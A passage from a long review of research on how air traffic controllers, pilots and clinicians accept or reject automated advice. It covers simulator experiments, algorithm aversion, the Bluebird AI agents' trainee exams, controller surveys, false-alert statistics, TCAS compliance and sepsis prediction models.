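Two other experiments tested a task more like that of the traffic managers who now receive SMART's recommendations, but the participants were FAA staff with no experience of the task. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, gave 16 people four minutes at a time to reroute five flights around a storm. Each flight had six possible routes, which the experimenters scored by weather, congestion and delay. An automated aid recommended either one route or three. The reliable version's single recommendation was the best route for four flights in five, while the unreliable version never recommended the best route.

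Half the participants saw three extra slides explaining when the aid would be reliable. When participants had little else to do, the slides made no difference to their scores, because everyone had time to check the alternatives. When participants also had to handle frequent messages and warnings, those who had seen the slides did much better. They reported relying on the aid more when it was reliable and less when it was not, while the others relied on it about equally in both cases. In Lee and See's terms, the slides improved the resolution of trust. Kelly had recommended this kind of training for controllers in 2003.

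Bad advice also did the most harm under heavy workload, when participants had the least time to notice it. This is a problem for human review of AI recommendations, because managers most want such tools on their busiest days. A single recommendation worked better than three when the aid was reliable. Woroch and colleagues suggested that three worked better when the aid was unreliable, but that difference was small and could have been due to chance.

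*Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools* (Woroch and Zingale, 2019) describes a follow-up in which eight more novices trained with slides alone, without the hands-on exercises the earlier group had. The hands-on group did better only in the first practice run. The researchers suggested that a good first impression might lead more people to adopt a tool, but their experiment could not test this because participants could not switch the aid off.

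Some experiments tested how people perform when a useful aid fails. Arathi Sethumadhavan, then a doctoral student at Texas Tech University, trained 72 people to control simulated air traffic with different amounts of automation. After the automation failed, those who had used more of it were worse at detecting collisions, according to General Aviation News (2009). In another simulation, experienced controllers performed better and felt less workload with a conflict aid that worked, but they detected a particular conflict better with no aid than with an inaccurate one. Operators can therefore accept an aid and benefit from it while it works, but do worse when it fails than they would have done without it.

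### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have run much larger experiments on whether ordinary people take a computer's advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do in their course. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

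*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, reported a partial remedy. People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Letting them make only very small adjustments worked about as well as letting them make larger ones.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved further toward the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The effect was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

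These findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants saw the model make mistakes and Logg's generally did not learn whether the advice was right. Later experiments support this reading. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol (2017) found that people used advice from a computer and from a person about equally at first, but bad advice made them cut back more sharply on the computer's advice than on the person's. Yoyo Hou and Malte Jung (2021) produced either aversion or appreciation by changing how they described the human and the algorithm, so neither seems to be a fixed attitude to machines.

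Controllers resemble Logg's professionals more than her lay participants. They are good at the task, and the alternative to the computer's advice is nearly always their own judgment. They also see how the advice turns out, often within minutes. This suggests they would be harder to persuade than the public and quick to drop a tool they see fail. The five experienced Swedish controllers do not fit this prediction, but they never saw a suggestion fail.

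### AI agents take a trainee's exam

Another way to decide whether an automated system deserves acceptance is to examine it as one would a person. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) did this with two programs that control simulated traffic by themselves. The work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides much of Britain's air traffic control.

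The team adapted the practical exams from the five-month course that all new NATS trainees take. Each program controlled traffic in a fictional sector during three 30-minute exercises, which its developers had not seen beforehand. Instructors watched and graded safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read their reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate had to be satisfactory in all of them to pass. The programs did not have to talk to pilots, and the exam did not assess the human qualities that instructors look for in trainees, such as resilience after a mistake.

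Neither program passed. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and in January 2025 the assessor judged it unsatisfactory in all four areas. Falcon searched for efficient flight paths and was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments to revise it, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. When they tested it again in August, it was satisfactory in every area except safety.

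Both programs kept the required separation throughout, but the assessor recorded safety failures where they had not *ensured* it. NATS teaches trainees to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if nobody says anything more. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. A program might calculate that they will miss each other by 6 nautical miles and clear the climb. A trainee should stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed each other, because the wind may change or a pilot may respond slowly. The assessor counted six such failures by Hawk, along with one unsafe instruction.

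A count of separation losses would have given both programs a perfect safety score, so the instructors' assessments added information that this simple measure missed. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, in which either a trainee or a program controlled the traffic. The instructors were fairly consistent. Their rankings correlated at 0.59 on average, and they disagreed about the programs no more than about the trainees.

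Still, instructors trained in one method may mark down a safe solution because it is unfamiliar. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's better marks for technique to its recognisable style, which it got from controllers, while Falcon's efficient paths looked less like what the course teaches. This is another example of strategic conformance, but with a profession's habits instead of one person's. No controller had to work beside either program, so the instructors' approval does not establish that controllers would accept either one as a colleague.

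### Simulators and liability

In all these experiments, a bad decision endangered nobody, and participants did not risk losing a licence or facing the liability that worries IFATCA. This could raise or lower acceptance. Controllers may accept a doubtful suggestion because a mistake would have no real consequences, as some of the Swedish participants apparently did. They may also reject a good one freely, knowing that nobody will ask them to justify it.

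Simulations are also too short to show how acceptance changes over time. Controllers in MAHALO's main experiment saw 18 suggestions, while a controller at work might see thousands before one is dangerously wrong. Over-reliance develops over that longer period, so not finding it in an afternoon's test is little evidence that it won't develop at work.

MUFASA's 256 replays came from only 16 controllers, so a few who were particularly contrary could have produced many of the 61 rejections. The results are better evidence that style can affect acceptance than of how large the effect would be in a control room.

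### When a match raises acceptance but not quality

In MUFASA, suggestions that matched users' own solutions were more acceptable to them but no safer. Westin concludes that personalised tools can influence acceptance and trust independently of how well they perform. A manufacturer could therefore raise its acceptance scores by making a tool imitate its users, without making it perform better.

The copy would also be useless as a second opinion. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in 5 conflicts out of 100. A perfect copy suggests the same poor solution each time, so the controller has no reason to object. Now suppose a second tool is also wrong in 5 conflicts out of 100, but its errors are unrelated to the controller's, and it agrees with the controller whenever both are right. Both would be wrong in only about one conflict in 400. They would disagree in nearly 10 conflicts out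 of 100, and the tool would be right in half of those. If the controller always stuck to his or her own plan, the acceptance rate would be 100% for the copy and about 90% for the second tool, even though only the second tool could have prevented mistakes.

Matching a tool's suggestions to a controller's habits helps when several solutions are equally safe. The controller recognises the suggestion, responds sooner and does not have to dispute it while traffic builds up. Some habits also include safety margins that the tool's designers may have overlooked, as the British assessors found. But personalised advice can cause trouble at a change of shift, when a controller takes over traffic that a colleague's version of the tool has arranged in an unfamiliar way.

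Westin and colleagues proposed in the 2015 paper that a new tool should begin by matching the controller's own methods and move gradually toward better solutions as trust grows. This would give controllers a reason to use the tool before they trusted it. However, their trust would rest on months of suggestions they would have chosen anyway, which are poor evidence of the quality of the different suggestions that follow. Controllers might have stopped checking by the time the suggestions change. They should at least know when the tool starts to depart from their own methods.

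A safer design would check every solution against the same safety standard and use the controller's preferences only to choose among those that pass. The MAHALO researchers suggested a similar design, an optimised adviser that lets controllers set preferences such as the gap they like to keep. Dietvorst's later experiments suggest that letting people make even small adjustments of this kind could make them much more willing to use such an adviser.

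## Surveys and interviews with controllers

Simulator studies show how controllers respond to a particular tool over a few hours or days. To identify the kinds of automation that controllers would refuse to work with at all, researchers have mostly asked them. Marek Bekier did this for a doctorate at the University of New South Wales, working with Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson.

### Where controllers draw the line

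*Automation acceptance in air traffic management* (Bekier, 2013) begins with an online survey that asked controllers how willing they would be to accept each of two fictitious decision-making tools. The usual explanations, such as trust, age and job satisfaction, explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in willingness. The factors that mattered also changed with the purpose of the tool.

Acceptance depended more clearly on what a tool would do. Bekier looked for a "tipping point" between no automation and full automation where people stop accepting it, and found it where the tool took decision-making away from the controller. Svensson and Peukert (2022) note in *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* that controllers would let software organise the material for a decision, but few approved of a tool that made the decision for them.

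On the National Research Council's ten-level scale, that limit is around level 6, where the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. It is debatable whether a busy controller with a few seconds to object is still making the decision.

FAST was on the acceptable side of the tipping point because controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth were free to ignore its landing order, but they suppressed it anyway. The tipping point therefore shows which tools controllers are likely to refuse, but not which of the remaining tools they will use.

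Bekier later found the same tipping point among people who were not controllers. They had no controller's job or licence to lose, so fear of job loss or blame cannot fully explain the tipping point. People may dislike being responsible for a task while something else makes the decisions.

The line can move, however. In a later experiment, researchers trained 40 people on a computer-based air traffic control program and gave each two exercises, one with automated help and one without. After working with the automation, participants became less willing to accept high levels of it. Letting operators try a tool may therefore not win them over. One exercise may be long enough to notice a tool's faults but too short to learn how to work around them. By contrast, the Dallas team's opinion of FAST rose over three years, during which the engineers kept correcting the software. Or the participants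 may have expected too much of automation at first, in which case their lower acceptance was better calibrated.

Acceptance also varies by use among other aviation staff. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, but two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use, according to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*.

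### What controllers praise and complain about

Since trust and job satisfaction explained so little, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson looked for better explanations in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (2011). They interviewed 20 controllers at one European air traffic provider for about half an hour each, asking what the controllers liked and disliked about their current tools and what they would insist on in a new one. They then sorted the controllers' descriptions into three groups: user-friendliness (how easy a tool is to use), functionality (whether it suits its purpose) and quality (mainly whether it is reliable and accurate).

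| What controllers described | User-friendliness | Functionality | Quality | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best features of present tools | 37.2% | 58.1% | 4.7% | 43 |
| Worst features of present tools | 45.1% | 35.5% | 19.4% | 31 |
| Features to insist on in a new tool | 52.9% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 51 |

Bekier's thesis calls all three factors important predictors of acceptance, but the percentages are only shares of the words and phrases that controllers used. The researchers did not test whether controllers who mentioned user-friendliness more also accepted more automation. When Bekier tested the three factors statistically on people who were not controllers, they predicted very little. They might predict acceptance better among controllers, who know how a badly designed display hampers their work in heavy traffic.

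The counts are also a poor guide to what matters most. Only two of the 43 favourable mentions concerned quality, yet no controller would want an unreliable radar display. Bekier and colleagues suggest that controllers almost take stability and accuracy for granted, which would explain why they rarely praise them.

The interviews show more clearly which tasks controllers want to keep. Controllers named radar work, including finding and resolving conflicts, as the most motivating part of their day, and their most common complaint was having no traffic. Bekier and colleagues concluded that employers would find it easier to automate dull, standardised tasks such as routine coordination and handoffs. Automating conflict resolution is more contentious. Controllers enjoy that work, and having a computer do it alone would cross the tipping point between accepting automation and rejecting it.

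All 20 controllers also said that automation could not perform their core tasks better than people. The researchers admitted that the question was leading.

### A survey in which trust mattered

*Cleared for Takeoff* (Schon, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Bekier. The researchers, led from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), surveyed 83 controllers online about using AI at work. Their analysis combined the Technology Acceptance Model with two related models, one for AI and one for workplace technology. The combined model explained 78.5% of the variance in controllers' intention to use AI, and both trust and emotion had statistically significant effects.

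Variance measures how much people's answers differ, as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose controllers rate their intention from 1 to 7, and someone who guessed the average for each of them would typically be off by 1.5 points. A model that explains 78.5% of the variance cuts that typical error to about 0.7 points. One that explains 4% to 7%, as in Bekier's survey, only cuts it to a little over 1.4.

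The 78.5% describes how well all the model's predictors together, not trust alone, account for differences in controllers' intention to use AI. It is not the share of controllers who intend to use AI. The figure would be the same if every controller had rated their intention two points lower, as long as the scale had room for the lower answers.

Schon and colleagues also found that trust mediated the link between transparency and willingness to use AI. Controllers who thought AI was more transparent tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more were more inclined to use it. If transparency leads to trust and trust leads to use, a clearer display will increase use only if it first increases trust. But a single survey cannot establish that order, because controllers who already like the idea of AI may rate it as more transparent and trustworthy for that reason. In the MAHALO simulations,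 explanations did not raise acceptance overall.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Much of the gap between 4% to 7% and 78.5% probably comes from what the researchers compared. Job satisfaction and age describe controllers, and there is no strong reason why either should affect whether they accept a particular tool. Models of technology acceptance use people's opinions of the technology itself. Their questionnaires commonly ask whether using a system would be a good idea and whether the person would intend to use it if it were available. People who say yes to the first question will usually say yes to the second, so a high percentage may partly reflect how similar the questions are.

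The studies also asked about different tools. Bekier's controllers judged descriptions of two tools that would take part in making decisions. Schon and colleagues asked about AI support, which a controller might picture as anything from a weather forecast to a machine that gives instructions to pilots. A controller's general attitude to AI is a good guide to their general intention to use it, but may be little help in predicting whether they would accept a specific tool that crosses the line Bekier found.

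These statistics can also miss a cause that everyone shares. If all controllers distrusted a tool equally and refused it for that reason, trust would explain none of the differences between them, because there would be none. The same would happen if they all trusted their equipment equally. Pybus (2022), in *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, suggests that controllers may take trust in their systems as given and have more doubts about why managers want to introduce them. Bekier's low figure therefore shows that trust poorly predicted which controllers would accept his tools, but it does not rule out trust as a reason controllers in general accept or refuse automation.

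The size of the German sample matters less. A model can fit a small group too well by chance, but even with ten predictors and 83 respondents, the usual correction would lower 78.5% only to about 75.5%. Who responded could matter more, since a survey about AI may attract people with strong feelings about it. The German study also came fourteen years after the interviews that followed Bekier's first survey, and controllers who use AI at home may have firmer opinions of it than earlier controllers had of an imaginary tool.

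The German result is good evidence that controllers' feelings about AI, trust in it and stated intentions are correlated, but weak evidence that raising trust would make them use a particular tool. Bekier's figure is closer than the German result to the weak average correlation that Patton calculated between trust and behaviour.

### Intention is not use

Most controllers had no AI tool in 2025, so they could not have acted on an intention to use one. A year after the survey, DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) still described the centre's AI tools for controllers as demonstrators.

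Controllers may also be unsure what they are being asked to use. For a thesis on aviation law, *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*, Hendrikse (2025) surveyed controllers and found that most did not trust AI, although none could say how air traffic management currently used it. Their distrust may be sensible caution about something unfamiliar. But it can hardly be based on how AI tools have performed in their own work, so it might change quickly once they had used one.

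Controllers often have no choice about using a new tool. Pybus interviewed approach controllers at Heathrow who had to switch to time-based separation, a system that spaces landing aircraft by time instead of a fixed distance. A fixed distance wastes runway time in a strong headwind, because each aircraft takes longer to cover it. Because the switch was mandatory, usage records would not have distinguished enthusiasts from sceptics.

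The controllers' opinions still mattered to the result. Pybus argues that an organisation gets the full benefit of a new system only when its users embrace it and find new ways to work with it. The controllers he interviewed had come to accept time-based separation. They said it was easy to use, they could see its benefits, and its developers had consulted controllers during the design. As with FAST, these factors were all present together, so the interviews don't show how much each contributed to acceptance.

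### Knowing where a tool fails

Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers, lasting an hour on average. They did this research for Project Bluebird, the partnership that built the AI agents Hawk and Falcon.

These controllers relied every day on tools they knew were imperfect. One described a conflict detection tool that flagged many possible conflicts whenever an aircraft needed to climb, at least half of them false, and said controllers had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time, and watched it more closely in situations where it had misled them before.

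Procter and Rouncefield conclude that the work is safe with imperfect tools because controllers know where each tool fails and what to do instead. They describe trust as having "contours", meaning that a controller trusts a tool almost completely in some situations and hardly at all in others. Lee and See's specificity is a similar idea. A single rating would hide this pattern, because two controllers could both rate their trust in a tool at 7 out of 10 while distrusting it in different situations.

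Controllers learn these contours partly from one another. In Britain they work in watches, groups that share a shift pattern, and swap tips about what a tool is good for. Different watches use the same tool differently. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) add in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* that trust in tools depends on trust in colleagues and institutions, and call this arrangement a "trust architecture". A controller working beside a familiar, experienced colleague may leave some agreements unspoken and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. The same controller works more formally with someone newly qualified, relying on the training system to have made them competent.

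Controllers judge a tool in a similar way, drawing on their own experience, colleagues' stories about unusual cases, an understanding of how the tool works, and comparison with other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on a tool alone. Controllers would have no such stories about a new AI system, and a software update could make some stories wrong. Developers can partly make up for this by describing the system's limitations and possible failures. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023), a review of 236 articles, finds that this information can increase acceptance and trust.

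The explanation for why the work is safe is plausible, but the observations do not prove it. Procter and Rouncefield did not measure how often controllers recognised a tool's mistakes. Controllers can describe only the failures they have noticed, and a tool's most dangerous faults may be ones nobody on the watch has encountered. People can also be wrong about their own habits, as participants in the Swedish experiment on rejected advice were.

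### Transparency can lower trust

In another Bluebird study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. For a chosen aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft the program was taking into account. For Falcon, which plans all the flights together, the display also showed the planned paths.

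The controllers used this information to find fault with Hawk. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it was catching up, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers thought Hawk was too cautious. They also could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans gave the controllers more information but were harder for them to follow.

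One controller described growing more negative about a program as it repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers decide whether to trust a program. They also conclude that controllers may still distrust a transparent and safe program if its work falls below controllers' professional standards.

This complicates the German finding that transparency works through trust. Showing people how a tool works should make them trust it more if it is competent, but gives them reasons to trust it less if it is not. A survey about AI in general cannot separate these cases, because respondents have no particular tool to judge. The Bluebird findings are preliminary, and the controllers were observers with no responsibility for the traffic. But the researchers included people who had developed and tested the programs, so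 they had little reason to exaggerate the criticism.

### Who answers, and who asks

Svensson and Peukert surveyed 113 Swedish controllers and held workshops with 35. The respondents expected more automation in future, along with more work, less safety and, most consistently, a poorer grasp of the traffic. They valued their current conflict detection tools but did not want to become a backup for a machine. One said in a workshop, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work".

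Small changes in the question may affect such gloomy answers. *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety* (Svensson, Forsell and Lundberg, 2021), an earlier survey, found that controllers expected safety to increase with automation as long as it worked as expected. Svensson and Peukert summarise that survey as finding that controllers expected safety to fall. Both descriptions could be fair if many controllers doubt that the automation will work as expected, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled about what controllers think.

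The Swedish sample was also old for a study of future automation. Of the 113 respondents, 91 were at least 40 and only one was 30 or younger, so many will retire before the most advanced tools arrive. *In automation we trust* (Langford, Kille and colleagues, 2022) included former controllers in its Australian survey, although they will not have to work with new tools. They may speak more freely, but they have less at stake and may be remembering older equipment.

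People with strong views are often more willing to respond, which can badly distort the results. Suppose 100 of a centre's 400 controllers oppose a new tool and the other 300 have no objection. If half of the opponents reply to a survey but only a tenth of the others do, the researchers will receive 50 replies against the tool and 30 from people who do not mind it. They will report that 62.5% of respondents oppose the tool, although only 25% of the controllers do. Enthusiasts could distort a survey in the same way.

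Who asks the questions also matters. Svensson and Peukert distributed their questionnaire through managers. Pybus was a manager at NATS, which employed the controllers he interviewed and sponsored his research. He promised them anonymity and found no mistrust of management or its motives. That may have been true, but controllers who mistrusted management had an obvious reason not to tell a manager. In Dallas, some of the FAST team's worries about job cuts and blame came out only after many months of working with the engineers.

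Such conversations are still the best way to learn why controllers object to a tool, because a log of rejected advice would look the same whether they feared for their jobs or thought the advice was poor. Researchers could test whether stated trust predicts behaviour by questioning controllers before a tool arrives and comparing each person's answers with their use of it six months later. Controllers would have to let researchers link their answers to their work records, and many would refuse unless they were sure their employer would never see the results.

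## Records of how operators respond to alerts

A controller who ignored an alert may have distrusted the system, or may have looked at the traffic and seen that nothing was wrong. To judge which is more likely from an alert log, a reader needs to know how many of the alerts warranted a response, and most usually do not when danger is rare.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an alerting system monitors 100,000 pairs of aircraft, and 100 of those pairs will come too close unless somebody acts. The system detects 99% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It gives 99 true alerts and 999 false ones (1% of the 99,900 safe pairs). About ten in every eleven alerts are false, although the system classifies 99% of all pairs correctly. If 1,000 of the pairs were dangerous, the same system would give 990 true alerts and 990 false ones.

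Most such systems calculate a danger score and give an alert when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more real dangers. The table shows this trade-off for the same 100,000 pairs, assuming that the scores of safe and dangerous pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Dangerous pairs detected | Dangerous pairs missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
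|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99.9 | 0.1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 94 | 6 | 100 | 48% |
| Very high | 82 | 18 | 10 | 89% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low detects five more dangerous pairs but adds about 900 false alerts. Lowering it further to very low adds another 4,000 false alerts and detects less than one more dangerous pair.

These figures assume that operators answer every alert. If the 999 false alerts at the low threshold led controllers to ignore a tenth of the true ones, they would deal with only 89 dangerous pairs, compared with 94 at the high threshold if they answered every alert there. A less sensitive system can therefore be safer if operators answer a larger share of its true alerts.

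Hospital staff have deliberately accepted missing some cases to reduce false positives. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The developers of its replacement chose a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alerts. The new alert detected 76% of cases, just short of their 80% target.

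False alerts are also common in air traffic control. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in US en route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of minimum safe altitude warnings. The FAA had largely disabled this second kind of warning at Guam before a 1997 crash. The estimates were based partly on how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded. That is a reasonable way to count nuisances, but it means the figures can't be used to judge whether controllers were right not to respond.

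The share of false alerts can be far higher. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a system covering West African upper airspace sent to controllers over 11 months, about one a day, and judged 313 of them false. Technical problems were among the causes, so better equipment could presumably have prevented some of the false alerts.

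### Do false alerts make controllers ignore true ones?

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency of operators who have received many false alerts to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Investigators have partly blamed it for some aircraft collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in radar data surrounding 495 conflict alerts from US en route centres. They classified each alert as true or false and checked whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's path.

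Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 28% to 58%. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true ones or answered them more slowly, as would be expected if false alerts led controllers to neglect true ones. Those centres did have more unanswered alerts, but the additional ones did not appear to be true alerts. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the same research with slightly different counts, also reports that centres with more false alerts did not have more losses of separation.

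The researchers' explanation is that controllers had often acted before the alert came. Watching for conflicts is their main job, and conflict alert gives only a couple of minutes' warning, so a controller has often already seen the problem and turned an aircraft. A controller who has done this loses little by ignoring the alert, whether it is true or false.

Conflicts that were hard to visualise were a worrying exception to this explanation. In these cases, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. In research on alarms, reliance usually means assuming that all is well while the system is silent, and compliance means acting when it gives an alert. So controllers seem to have waited for the system more often when conflicts were hardest to see for themselves, and then responded less readily to its alerts. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithms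 needed no substantial change, but that designers might modify the system to help with these conflicts.

The study covered five facilities, too few to rule out a small effect. All had a much lower share of false alerts than the West African system, and controllers who had seen two real alerts in 11 months might well behave differently.

The effect did appear in a laboratory experiment. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less, and their tracking improved because they had more attention for it. Checking the traffic took their attention off the tracking task, whereas controllers are already watching the traffic. This suggests that false alerts do the most harm when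 checking them interrupts other work.

### How often pilots follow TCAS

Pilots have less freedom than controllers to dismiss an alert. TCAS, the cockpit collision avoidance system, issues instructions called resolution advisories, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". Pilots must follow them immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025), a notice from BAZL, the Swiss aviation regulator. Before the 2002 Überlingen collision, one of the crews followed the controller instead.

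The most recent large set of measurements comes from Eurocontrol. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The analysis includes 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, most of them scored by two methods.

| Pilots' response | Strict method, after 8 s | Lenient method, after 8 s | Strict method, after 12 s | Lenient method, after 12 s |
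|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advisory | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite to the advisory | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

The strict method checks only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. If it is still climbing 8 seconds later, the strict method can count the response as opposite, even if the pilot has already slowed the climb. The lenient method allows 5 seconds for the pilot to react, then checks whether the vertical speed is changing fast enough in the right direction.

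The strict method is too harsh at 8 seconds. An aircraft in level flight that gets a "descend" advisory needs about 3.1 seconds of normal acceleration to reach the required rate. With 5 seconds of reaction time, the total is 8.1 seconds, so a pilot who did exactly what the international standard expects would narrowly fail. The arithmetic therefore supports the lenient method, which IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends, although IATA also has an interest in figures that make its members look better.

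Even by the lenient method, only 55% of responses were fully correct. Another 31% were too weak and 9% were missing, but about 90% of pilots at least changed their vertical speed in the right direction. The 55% figure alone could give the false impression that nearly half of pilots ignore TCAS.

Compliance varied with the instruction. By the lenient method, pilots followed 62% to 69% of advisories to level off, but 30% of those to climb and 34% of those to descend. Pilots told to level off were usually about to do so anyway, because they were approaching the altitude air traffic control had assigned. Pilots in level flight had to leave their assigned altitude, and in 24 of 38 such cases they did not respond within 8 seconds. There were few cases, but pilots seem to follow an instruction more readily when it matches what they already planned to do, as controllers did in the experiments on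 strategic conformance.

Not following the advice appears to reduce the vertical separation between aircraft. In close encounters with a single climb or descend advisory, the average vertical separation was about 460 feet when the pilot followed the advisory and about 280 feet when the pilot did not respond. Those averages come from only 7 and 26 cases, respectively, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

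Radar data cannot show why pilots failed to comply. Onboard recorders could show pilots' responses more precisely, but *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study last updated in 2025, notes that their data are not generally available for logistic, commercial and legal reasons.

### The reasons pilots give

Eurocontrol and IATA had already asked pilots for their reasons in a survey at the end of 2016. About 3,800 pilots replied, and 1,387 of them had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years. *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) lists 131 answers about why pilots had not followed one:

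- 45% had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by sight.
- 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond.
- 11% were close to the ground.
- 4.6%, or six pilots, did not trust TCAS.
- 3.8% had contradictory instructions from air traffic control.

About 38% of the cases might have been legitimate, according to the study, including those near the ground and those where the advisory was too short. Seeing the other aircraft did not count as a valid reason. US rules, however, let a crew decline an advisory if they have definitely sighted the aircraft that caused it, so whether the same behaviour counts as sound judgment or non-compliance can depend on the country.

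Eurocontrol's stricter view is justified because the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one TCAS has detected, and the other crew may be depending on a coordinated manoeuvre. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the research, describes a case from November 2011 in which a Finnair crew kept another aircraft in sight and continued descending despite an advisory to climb. The other crew had correctly followed their advisory to descend. With both aircraft descending, TCAS had to reverse that advisory and tell the other crew to climb.

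The survey suggests that distrust of TCAS explains little of the non-compliance. Pilots can believe that TCAS is reliable and still think they have better information at that moment. This fits Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence better than the idea that pilots disregard systems they distrust. However, pilots might find it easier to report that they could see the traffic than to admit that they responded slowly or made a mistake.

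Pilots' own accounts also imply that they failed to follow only about 11% of advisories, far fewer than the radar study found. Weak responses probably explain much of the gap. Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* breaks down what pilots said they had done instead: 46% made no manoeuvre, 35% changed their vertical speed too little, 13% changed it too much and 6% went the opposite way. If 11% is right, weak responses made up about 4% of all advisories by the pilots' accounts, compared with 31% by radar. The two sources are much closer on missing and opposite responses, which together made up about 6% by the pilots' accounts and about 10% by radar. Many pilots may have responded too weakly without realising it, which a questionnaire about their trust or reasons would not reveal.

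Training could help with this. Of the pilots who had followed their advisories, 46% had known in advance that a simulator session would include one, compared with 58% of those who had not followed theirs. Airbus offers a more direct solution by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. The crew then accepts TCAS's instructions mainly by leaving the autopilot on, so a slow or weak reaction from the pilot no longer matters.

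### Two sepsis alerts

Hospitals have tried to predict sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and is a leading cause of death among hospital patients. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to miss. A doctor or nurse who receives an alert has to leave other work to check on the patient, so false alerts disrupt their work more than they disrupt the work of a controller who is already watching the traffic.

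In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in 2021, conducted independently of Epic. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier findings as showing that the model detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

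Some of the model's correct predictions were also of little use. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to detect signs that clinicians were already worried. The conflict alerts that came after controllers had acted also repeated what operators already knew, but that can be useful in a backup alarm, whereas a prediction tool is supposed to provide new information.

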